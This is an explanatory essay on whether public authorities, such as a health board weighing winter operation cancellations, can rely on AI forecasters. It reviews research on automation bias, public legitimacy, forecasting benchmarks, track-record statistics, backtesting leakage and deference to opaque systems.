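Automation bias means following a machine too readily. Suppose the health authority's forecaster gives a 30% chance of an epidemic wave because it used last year's count of staffed beds. If the board cancels January's operations even though the correct count is in the same briefing, it makes an error of commission. If the forecaster doesn't account for a doctors' strike and nobody in the room mentions it either, the board makes an error of omission.

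In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave the name "algorithm aversion" to rejecting a machine too readily. They found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it do better than a human. For example, a director who was once given a forecast of a 15% risk before a disastrous January may ignore the machine for years.

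Selective adherence means following a machine's forecast when it fits what one already believes. A board that wants to cancel might accept a forecast of 30% immediately but ask for a second opinion on a forecast of 12%.

### Experiments with officials

Most experiments before 2025 used simple scores or warnings. In an early experiment from 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students watch instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of the important events, while those with one responded correctly to only 59% of the events it failed to flag.

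Later experiments on government decisions found less automation bias. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, in which participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. In the first, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result, but participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, did not differ significantly between human and algorithmic predictions.

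The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that a recent scandal had made them cautious. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. If that explanation is right, the civil servants' caution may fade as they forget the scandal.

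*'Just like I thought'* (2023) tested how Dutch police officers responded to a mock system for predicting crime. The officers showed selective adherence, meaning that they trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Such officers may well reject an obviously bad recommendation, but an accurate system won't easily correct them when they are wrong.

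*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined real decisions at a child-protection hotline in the United States, where software gave staff a risk score for each call. A fault made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They had information about the family from the call itself. Hospital managers might spot a wrong bed count in the same way, but they have no similar information about how an epidemic will develop.

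Professionals can also be too sceptical of machine forecasts. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. US national-security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, and this made them less accurate. Officials who are used to making their own forecasts may therefore give too little weight to a good machine forecast.

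### Newer studies with language models

Language models usually explain their answers, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by experts from many countries, finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, though its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether users are accountable.

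Some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave diagnostic advice from ChatGPT to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. For one group, the researchers planted mistakes in the advice on three of the six cases. That group scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the group without planted mistakes. The gap probably overstates automation bias, because the second group also had correct advice on the three cases where the first group had none. The trial had no group without advice, which would have shown how much harm the mistakes themselves did.

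There is less research on public officials. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, tested staff at Ireland's central bank. Generative AI improved the quality of their work on a document-comprehension task but lowered it on a data-analysis task, so some staff probably relied on it when it made their work worse. The OECD warns that civil servants who use AI to design policy may develop automation bias and selective adherence, and calls for more research.

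Employers also can't design checks for tools they don't know about. The Joint Research Centre (2026), the European Commission's research service, interviewed 31 people in eight public administrations and found that civil servants often use commercial AI tools outside official channels.

### Can people tell good forecasting advice from bad?

The most relevant experiment on forecasting used members of the public. For *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues recruited 1,152 people online in November 2023 and asked them to forecast six quantities for the end of the year, including the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December.

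Every participant could consult a chatbot. One group used GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, instructed to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Another group used the same model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, the frequencies of similar past events. The control group used a much weaker model instructed not to give forecasts. The researchers excluded 161 people who failed an attention check or didn't use their chatbot, so the results cover 991 people.

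On average, people with the good assistant made errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people with the poor assistant made errors 28% smaller. The difference between these two groups could easily be chance. Yet when the researchers asked each assistant directly for its own forecasts, the poor one did worse on all six questions. Its figure for the Mediterranean was nearly six times the true number, while the good assistant's was 20% too high.

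Much of the poor assistant's success came from a question about bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency. Many participants apparently confused the hash rate with bitcoin's price and gave figures that were far too low, but users of the poor assistant did so less often. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues chose to test this exclusion after seeing the data, so the result is weaker evidence than their main one, but the confusion makes the exclusion reasonable.

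Even then, people with the poor assistant did better than the control group. Perhaps discussing numbers with a capable model made them think harder, or gave them a rough idea of how large the answer should be. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that they recognised bad advice. The experiment couldn't test that directly, because each participant had only one assistant and couldn't compare the two.

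The group forecasts suggest that people didn't filter out the bad advice very well. A group's median forecast is usually better than most of its members' forecasts, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Excluding the bitcoin question, the median forecasts from users of the poor assistant had nearly twice the error of the control group's, probably because bad advice had pushed many people in the same direction. A health board whose five members all consult the same chatbot may have the same problem, and their agreement would look like five separate opinions.

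The experiment also had no group without AI, so it can't show that either assistant was better than no assistant. The participants forecast quantities, while the health board needs a probability that is accurate near its 20% threshold.

Current machine forecasters are far better than GPT-4 Turbo, so people may be less able to improve their forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with chess, where human help improved computers' play for about a decade from 1994 and then stopped being useful. If forecasting goes the same way, officials who adjust a good forecast will usually make it worse. They could still usefully check its inputs, since spotting an outdated bed count takes no forecasting skill.

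### Rules that require a person to check

Many governments guard against machine error by requiring a person to oversee the machine. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies, including the EU's GDPR and Canada's rules for federal agencies. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Others require that officials be free to overrule the machine, or that their involvement be "meaningful".

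Green finds two flaws in policies that require people to check algorithms. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do this checking. The policies also make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to junior staff, who become what Elish called a "moral crumple zone".

The power to overrule a machine isn't enough, because overruling helps only if the machine was wrong in more than half of the cases an official overrules. Suppose a machine recommends the right action in 90 cases out of 100, and an official overrules it in ten cases chosen at random. On average, she will correct one mistake and create nine new ones, leaving 82 right decisions.

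The hotline staff show that people can sometimes pick the right cases. Green also writes mainly about decisions on individuals, such as whether a judge should release a defendant before trial, and he defines human oversight as a person's judgement when the algorithm produces a particular prediction. A health board has more time and staff but far less practice, because it makes its January decision once a year, while a hotline worker handles many calls a week.

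Green wants institutions to do more of the checking before anyone uses an algorithm. An agency would have to justify in writing why it wants to use one for high-stakes decisions, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. This seems right for a permanent system like a patient-risk score, but it would be impractical for a one-off question about an epidemic or a war. The agency could still test in advance how its staff use forecasts on such questions.

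The health authority could test whether its managers catch random variation in forecasts by using a method from *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts* (2026), a field experiment on college admissions. The method measures whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same applicant, so researchers don't need to know which decision was right. In October, the authority could give two groups of managers identical briefings except for the forecast. One group would see 18% and the other 37%, both taken from single runs of the same model on the same question. If the groups make different decisions, the managers are not correcting for the model's random variation.

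### What makes people check more carefully?

Accountability seems to help. In a follow-up to the cockpit study, Skitka and colleagues found that students made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy. *Computer Says No* (2021) explains that people who feel accountable examine their decisions more thoroughly and consider more information. So the official responsible for the decision should know before the meeting that an auditor may ask how she checked the forecast.

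Explanations do not reliably reduce over-reliance on a machine's answers. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier human studies, they can increase it, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem oneself. A probability such as 30% is rarely that easy to check.

*Trusting the Tool* also reports that over-reliance falls when people have to decide before they see the machine's recommendation. The board could ask each member to write down a probability before the analyst reveals the forecast. But this might encourage selective adherence, since a member who has written 10% has a position to defend. The board could reduce that risk by agreeing beforehand how to combine the numbers. If the members' average is 14% and the machine's forecast is 30%, equal weighting gives 22%, just above the threshold.

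Showing the forecast less often may help too. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports an experiment in which people who always received an algorithm's advice often failed to notice when it was especially useful. People responded more to advice given only at selected times.

A half-day course on chatbots could make officials more confident without making them much better at checking forecasts. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a national-security task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, while those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it. Over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

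### How the public judges decisions made with AI

Patients whose operations the board cancels can't inspect how it used the forecast, but they will judge whether it had the right to decide that way. Researchers usually study this perceived legitimacy with vignettes, short descriptions of a decision that vary between groups of respondents.

Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), used vignettes about the EU's annual budget with 572 people in Germany. One group read that politicians decide the budget. Another read that an AI system proposes a budget and politicians pass it, and a third that the AI system decides alone. Respondents rated each process from 1 to 5. The table gives the differences from the ratings for politicians alone:

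| What people rated | AI proposes, politicians decide | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' influence (input legitimacy) | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Fairness of the process (process legitimacy) | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Chance of achieving the goals (output legitimacy) | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Agreement with the decision (output legitimacy) | +0.03 | −0.35 |

In the middle column, only the first difference is statistically significant. Even the largest difference in the table is only an eighth of the rating scale's range. Politicians also scored low on citizens' influence, with an average of 1.9.

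A later experiment, *With AI through the energy crisis* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026), gave similar results. It surveyed 1,205 people in Germany in 2022 about choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version an AI system proposed the sites, and in the other a citizens' council did. A regional authority made the final decision in both. Respondents rated citizens' influence 0.23 points lower in the AI version, but their other ratings showed no detectable difference. Describing energy supply as a matter of national security had no detectable effect either. The gap might be smaller in a comparison with ordinary officials, since a citizens' council is an unusually open way to choose sites.

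These results suggest that people mind AI support much less when a human makes the final decision. They might accept machine forecasts even more readily, because a forecast leaves the choice of policy to people, while the AI in both experiments proposed the policy itself. Acceptance may also depend on the data behind the forecast. Earlier work by Waldman and Martin, cited by Lünich and colleagues, found that people consider decisions less legitimate when they rest on general data from the internet than when they rest on data collected for the purpose. A forecast from the hospitals' own admissions data might therefore be easier to defend than one from a model that searched the web.

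### Do explanations raise acceptance?

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested two vignettes about algorithmic decisions in the Netherlands, one involving a refused visa and the other a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more than making the algorithm available for inspection, but the effects differed between the two cases. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht argue that authorities can gain enough acceptance by publishing justifications for their decisions, without disclosing the whole system.

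Explanations can also create unwarranted trust. In a small 2019 experiment with a nutrition app, Malin Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations, which told users nothing about how the app had reached its advice, produced about as much trust as real ones. A health authority might likewise win acceptance by publishing a fluent but inaccurate rationale.

### From a survey to a cancelled operation

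People who spend a few minutes reading a vignette about a machine forecast lose nothing by accepting the forecast. In England, Ofqual's plan to set exam grades with a statistical model caused far less anger before pupils got their results than afterwards, when those who had lost university places protested in the streets. A survey in the spring, before the results, would probably have missed most of that anger.

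Opinions about the policy can also matter far more than opinions about AI. In the wind-turbine experiment, people who liked wind power were much more likely to agree with the decision and to call the process fair. On a common scale, the link between liking wind power and agreeing with the decision was 0.63, while the use of AI made a difference of only about 0.03. Similarly, patients waiting for a hip replacement may condemn the board's use of a forecast mainly because they wanted the operation.

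Respondents may barely have noticed the AI either. When Lünich and colleagues asked how large a part technology played in the process, people who had read the AI version rated it about 3.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.2 among those who had read about the citizens' council. With such a weak contrast, the experiment could have missed a real effect. Both German experiments also took place before the release of ChatGPT, so respondents may have imagined something quite different from today's language models.

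Whether an authority has the right to rely on a forecast depends on arguments about how it decides and whether people can challenge it, so these ratings can't establish that right. The health authority can still use surveys to learn what it has failed to explain. It would learn more about how people react to a real decision by interviewing patients whose operations it has cancelled, including those who would have preferred to take the risk in January.

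## How much of a track record is enough?

Patients who doubt the forecast behind their cancelled operations may ask how good the forecaster has been. The health board could answer with a published score, but a score is useful only if it covers enough questions and those questions resemble the one about beds in January.

### Where machine forecasters stand

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from forecasting sites and betting markets. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the best of them, from the company Cassi AI, was 0.41, which means that a gap at least as large as the one observed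 would occur about 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate.

By October the best AI forecasters scored 68.8, almost the same as superforecasters at 68.9, while ordinary people scored 62.8 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). On this scale, answering 50% every time earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100, so even the best forecasters scored closer to guessing than to perfect foresight.

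The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems have been answering different questions since. The institute adjusts for how hard the questions are, but acknowledges this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It promised a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be public yet.

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and machines answer the same new questions each season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, with a p-value of 0.935. That lead is roughly the difference between giving the right answer a 50% chance and giving it 49.9%. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the professionals still individually beat every bot in summer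 2026.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition, where they held five of the top ten places in August, including first. De Neufville had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but still says the Cup results are more like exhibition matches than stringent tests.

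### What the superforecasters object to

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but some of its objections are valid. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. ForecastBench uses the median of 39 people's forecasts, which captures some of the benefit of a group but leaves out discussion.

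Good Judgment also dislikes ForecastBench's questions. One asked whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and the company's government clients don't want forecasts of that kind. AI developers can also keep entering new systems, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who expected that, given enough attempts, one would eventually pass the human score by chance.

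The Metaculus results are a partial answer, because they come from fresh human forecasts and also show a small gap. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals were winning "by a large margin". They did so in the seasons up to mid-2025, but not in the two since.

### Did any system beat the market price?

For each question from a forecasting site or betting market, ForecastBench shows entrants the market's probability from ten days before the deadline. An entrant could submit that number as its forecast. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

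In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of more than 400,000 of these forecasts, Dominus (2026) calculated that an entrant that always repeated the market price would score 70.9 on market questions. In August, superforecasters had a score of 75.6 on those questions and Cassi's system had 76.6. ForecastBench's own simple models scored 51.5 when they were not given the price, barely better than always answering 50%. When they were given it, they scored 68.1, less than they would have scored by copying it exactly.

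Dominus then tested 527 entries against the price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for running so many tests, which is needed because some entries will beat the price by luck. Tested alone, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat it, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus thinks those figures are worth reporting because other people had singled out both before the analysis.

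This critique applies to the superforecasters as much as to the machines, so it doesn't contradict the claim of parity. Dominus says this too, and credits the institute with disclosing that access to the price helps. When Dominus asked about the scoring, the institute replied that the market price was the right reference for entrants that can use search and other tools.

Vaticinus Research, a small forecasting outfit, self-published a harsher analysis, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). It found that leading models added almost nothing to the price, while superforecasters added far more. The superforecaster result rests on a single round. Some systems have beaten market prices elsewhere, as AuditForecast did on short-term questions about share prices and sport.

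No market covers whether one region's hospitals will run out of beds, so the health board needs to know how its forecaster performs without a market price. ForecastBench's data-series questions are a better guide here. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table of those questions. That result is encouraging for a forecast of admissions, but much less so for a forecast of whether a government will fall.

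### Finding no difference is not the same as finding equality

A three-question test could easily show no significant difference between a superforecaster and coin flips. A high p-value may mean that two forecasters are equally good, or just that the test had too few questions to detect a difference.

For example, Metaculus's summer result showed a smaller gap between professionals and bots than its spring result, but it leaves more room for a large one. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) found a spring gap of 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a plausible range from 4.9 points in the professionals' favour to 2.4 in the bots'. The summer gap was 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935. If Wilson used the same kind of test as in the spring, that implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from about 6.6 points in the professionals'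 favour to 6 in the bots'.

An authority that wants to show its forecaster is good enough should decide beforehand how much worse than the alternative the forecaster can acceptably be, say 0.01 on the Brier score. It then needs enough questions for the plausible range for the difference in scores to exclude anything worse.

### How many questions does that take?

Suppose two forecasters answer the same *n* questions, and for each question we subtract one forecaster's squared error from the other's. If these differences have a standard deviation of *s*, their observed average estimates the true average difference, *d*, with a standard error of *s*/√*n*.

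A gap counts as significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true gap must be larger still, by another 0.84 standard errors, to allow for bad luck. So *d* must equal about 2.8 standard errors, and rearranging gives

*n* = 7.85 × *s*²/*d*².

If *s* is 0.15, the authority would need:

| True gap in Brier score | Independent questions needed |
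|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 70 |
| 0.02 | about 440 |
| 0.01 | about 1,770 |
| 0.005 | about 7,070 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed. The 0.15 is illustrative but seems realistic. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes another test of AI forecasters, calculates that it would take 2,200 to 15,500 predictions to detect the small differences it expects between leading models and the market. Those numbers fit an *s* of about 0.13.

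The same formula works for Metaculus's points. Given how much the scores varied in the spring, 99 questions would be enough to reliably detect only a gap of about 5 points or more. Confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions, or 17 tournaments of that size.

Checking calibration also takes many cases. If a forecaster gives 5% to events that happen 10% of the time, detecting the error takes about 185 cases, again with 80% power. Even then, the evidence would be only about 18 events where the authority expected nine. For the health board, the more worrying error is a forecast of 15% when the true chance is 25%, because the two fall on opposite sides of its 20% threshold. Detecting that error takes about 113 cases, which would take more than a century at one forecast each January.

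### Questions that share an answer

These numbers apply only if the questions are independent, and policy questions rarely are. If a flu wave fills one hospital in a region, it will probably fill the others, so correct forecasts for ten hospitals may amount to one correct forecast about flu.

When questions come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of *r*, a set of *n* questions is worth only about

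*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. With ten hospitals and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7. The authority would then need about 6,500 forecasts, not 1,770, to detect a gap of 0.01.

Human records have the same weakness. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 US elections, against 0.101 for the betting market Polymarket, with one race still uncounted. The superforecasters gave Democrats a higher chance than the market did in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all four. Those forecasts could reflect skill in judging each state, or one correct guess about the national mood. If the correlation between races is 0.3, the 16 races provide about as much evidence as three independent ones.

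### Does the record belong to the system now in use?

A forecaster's supplier may well replace it before it has answered 1,770 questions. ForecastBench waits 50 days before it adds a new entry to its main table. One record may also cover several versions of a forecaster, because developers can change their systems over time. Between January and July, Cassi AI changed how its system gathers and organises information, and Metaculus lets developers update their bots during a season.

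A new version doesn't have to start from nothing, though, because the authority can run it alongside the old one on the same questions. The two versions will agree on most questions, so the differences between their scores will vary much less. If *s* falls to 0.05, about 200 independent questions are enough to detect a gap of 0.01. An authority can reasonably require this comparison from a supplier before an update. It would be rash to skip it on the assumption that newer models are better, since they may be worse on one type of question that matters a great deal to health authorities.

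### Epidemics and other rare events

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested about 30 language models on quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly stop. One dataset was US measles cases from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. The models saw 12 weeks of rising case numbers, without being told what the numbers measured, and had to forecast a range of values for later weeks.

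More capable models forecast an epidemic better two weeks ahead but worse 20 weeks ahead. They were better at detecting its accelerating growth, so they raised the top of their forecast range to follow it. The epidemic then peaked, and the high figures turned out far too high. The same thing happened with COVID-19, US house prices before the 2008 crash, hyperinflation and simulated epidemics, but not when the numbers grew in a straight line before falling.

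Yes-or-no questions can hide large differences between forecasts. If the question is whether cases will pass 1,000, a forecaster that expects 2,000 and one that expects 2 million can give the same answer and get the same Brier score. Merrill and colleagues found that in a simulated world, more capable models had better Brier scores on long-range forecasts even as their full range of estimates got worse. ForecastBench has used yes-or-no scoring, though the institute planned to add questions about ranges this autumn.

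The results are less alarming for winter flu, where the data showed no such reversal, probably because flu grows less explosively. Telling the models that the data showed COVID-19 in a named country made the more capable ones better again, and a hint that the numbers described an infectious disease weakened the effect for measles. But knowledge didn't always help. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation, but it still followed the trend and gave central estimates about seven million times too high.

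A health authority facing an unfamiliar disease should ask for a range of case numbers as well as a single probability, and should not assume that a good score on elections and share prices carries over. A good average score also doesn't guarantee accuracy in every field. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The platforms' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

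For true disasters, there may be no way to check whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to events that happen 2% of the time, it takes almost 1,000 independent cases to detect the error. An authority can pool floods, epidemics and power failures to get more cases, but then it has to assume that skill at forecasting one carries over to the others.

A track record is also hard to establish for forecasts of distant events. Most of the questions that ForecastBench and Metaculus have scored resolved within months, so those scores don't show how accurate a model is about events years away. A forecast for 2031 takes five years to score, and nobody will still be using today's model by then.

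### Forecasting what a policy would do

Besides whether a wave is coming, the board wants to know how likely the hospitals are to overflow if it cancels the operations, and how likely if it doesn't. These are conditional forecasts, and good performance on ordinary questions may not extend to them. The blogger Scott Alexander, who spoke to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the institute had tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them. The researchers expected gradual improvement, but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. A new test is under way.

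Conditional forecasts are slow to score because the forecast for the option the board rejects can't be scored. Even accurate conditional forecasts can mislead. Suppose 30% of winters are severe, and hospitals overflow in 60% of severe winters and 5% of mild ones if the board doesn't cancel operations. Cancelling halves both figures. If the board cancels in 90% of severe winters and 10% of mild ones, hospitals will overflow in about 24% of the winters when it cancels and 7.5% of the winters when it doesn't. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would report those two numbers, and a careless reader would conclude that cancelling triples the risk of overflow, when it actually halves it.

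The board needs a causal forecast, which compares the two choices in the same winter. One approach is to ask for many conditional forecasts that hold other facts fixed, such as the number of flu cases in December. A machine can work through a thousand combinations, far more than a person would have the patience for. Alexander reports that at least one company does something similar, and that no study has shown how well it works.

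Nobody can replay a winter to check a causal forecast, so the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. These tests could show whether a model can tell causes from coincidences at all, but not whether it can do so in a hospital. For now, the board is better justified in using the machine's estimate of the wave but relying on its own trials and past data to estimate the effect of cancelling.

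### Testing on the past

A supplier with a new product can't wait years for a track record, so it may test the forecaster on past events instead, which is called backtesting. In 2026, for example, the supplier might ask the forecaster for the probability, as of December 2023, that a region's hospitals would overflow the following month, and score the answer immediately.

When a forecaster is tested on old questions, the outcomes may already be in its training data, as *Simulated Ignorance Fails* showed. A supplier's stated cut-off date for that data isn't always reliable, since later stages of training can add newer material. Web searches can also let in later information, both in these tests and when staff rerun an old forecast. *AIA Forecaster* says such foreknowledge is often the main limit on using old questions to judge a system.

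A few leaked answers can spoil a comparison. If a forecaster would score 0.15 on the Brier scale without leaks, but the answers to 5% of the questions leak and it gets those almost exactly right, its score improves by about 0.0075. That is most of the 0.01 gap that would have taken 1,770 questions to detect.

Hindsight can affect the questions as well. Someone who writes questions about past outbreaks will tend to remember the ones that became epidemics. A developer who tries 50 sets of instructions on the same ten winters and reports only the best result has partly fitted the forecaster to those winters. It is also usually impossible to compare the forecaster with people, because nobody can go back and ask superforecasters what they would have predicted in 2023.

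Backtests are still useful for rejecting bad forecasters, because one that does poorly even with some leaked answers is unlikely to do better on future events. To get evidence that a forecaster is good, the authority should collect live forecasts before it needs them. From the start of October, it could ask each week whether each of its ten hospitals will exceed a set number of admissions the following week, and store the answers without acting on them. By January it would have about 140 scored forecasts. With a correlation of 0.3 between hospitals, those are worth about 38 independent forecasts, or fewer if one week resembles the next. That is enough to detect a serious weakness, such as a Brier score 0.07 worse than the existing method's, but too few to detect a subtle one.

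### What record do human advisers have?

Hardly any human adviser could meet these standards. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock, now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, began collecting experts' political and economic predictions and comparing them with what happened. Harford recounts that the experts did barely better than chance. Superforecasters are a rare exception, but even their ForecastBench record is short. By August it was based on 521 data questions and only 57 market questions.

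Most human advisers have no forecasting score. An epidemiologist may have briefed the health board for 20 winters and never given it a probability. If she called a wave "unlikely" each time, nobody can say whether she was well calibrated. The board would be inconsistent if it rejected a machine for having answered only 300 questions and then relied on her experience.

A human forecaster at a regional health authority has some advantages that a score wouldn't capture. She might notice that the question ignores a planned strike, and the board can ask her why she has changed her mind. Her mistakes also affect only one region, while a widely used machine could mislead every health authority in the country in the same week. But a machine can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon, so an authority has less excuse for using one without a track record.

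The fairest comparison is with whatever the board would otherwise use. If it wouldn't hire a superforecaster, it doesn't need to know whether the machine's Brier score is 0.01 better or worse than a superforecaster's. If the alternative is last winter's average, and the machine's score is better by 0.05, about 70 independent questions would be enough to show the difference. The board could also start building a record for both the machine and the epidemiologist by having her answer the same weekly questions before she sees its forecasts.

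## Is it legitimate to defer to a forecaster no one can explain?

A good track record can show that a forecaster is accurate, but not that a public body has the right to act on numbers nobody can explain. Suppose the health board's epidemiologist puts the chance of a January wave at 12%, the machine gives 30%, and nobody can account for the difference. If the board adopts 30% as its own estimate, it defers to the machine about a fact. Cancelling operations only because the dashboard turned red is much harder to defend, because the board is then deferring to the machine about what to do.

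### The case for deferring

The argument for deferring about facts has three premises:

1. More accurate forecasts prevent harm.
2. An authority can show that a forecaster is reliable without explaining how it works.
3. Governments already defer, legitimately, to experts whose reasoning they can't follow.

If these are true, an authority may adopt the forecasts of an opaque system that has proved more reliable than the alternatives.

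To put a value on the first premise, suppose that half of all winters carry a 25% risk of a wave and the other half a 5% risk. An opaque forecaster can tell them apart, but a simple model that everyone understands gives 15% every year. With the simple model, the forecast never reaches the board's 20% threshold for cancelling, and the board loses an average of 1.5 million a winter. With the opaque one, it spends 2 million on cancelling in each risky winter and loses an average of 0.5 million in the others, which averages 1.25 million a winter. Insisting on an explanation would therefore raise the average loss by 250,000 a winter, some of which represents deaths.

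The philosopher Alex John London uses examples from medicine to argue that careful testing matters more than explanation where people understand causes poorly. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice".

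Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that doctors may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, and that this gives designers a reason to build the interpretable one. A forecaster prevents no harm if the board ignores it. This is a good practical point, but it doesn't give the board a reason to ignore an accurate forecaster.

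For the second premise, the philosopher Juan Durán offers computational reliabilism, a theory he and Nico Formanek first applied to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). The theory adapts Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, someone can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without knowing how the algorithm works, as long as the algorithm is reliable and there is outside evidence of that.

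In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Coglianese and Lehr (2019) make a similar case using the example of a thermometer. An inspector who fines a restaurant for storing food too warm needs to show that the thermometer is accurate and that she used it properly. Coglianese and Lehr think a government can likewise justify using a machine-learning system by explaining its purpose and design and publishing test results.

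Ministers do what the third premise describes whenever they take a virologist's advice. Coglianese and Lai argue in *Assessing Automated Administration* that human judgement is also a flawed standard, citing the well-documented errors and biases of officials and committees. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, think that if AI becomes more accurate and reliable than doctors, doctors will have at least a provisional duty to align their verdicts with its.

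### What makes a forecaster reliable?

Durán himself doesn't think accuracy is enough. His main example in *Beyond transparency* (2025) is a neural network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained to pick out criminals from about 1,850 identity photos. It scored 0.95 on a measure of how well a system separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it hadn't just memorised the photos. Durán still denies that Wu and Zhang were justified in believing anyone to be a criminal because of his face. Nothing in established criminology supports such an inference, and the researchers' choices of data and settings can produce high accuracy.

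Durán therefore looks for three kinds of evidence: technical performance, a connection with established science, and survival of criticism from other experts. For a bed forecaster, its scores would be evidence of performance, and outsiders' attempts to find its mistakes would provide the criticism. The connection with established science is harder to show if the forecaster is a language model, because the authority can make sure that it receives admissions and vaccination figures but can't see whether it uses them in a way an epidemiologist would accept. Computational reliabilism therefore gives an opaque forecaster less support than its slogan suggests, although good results on the other two tests could partly compensate.

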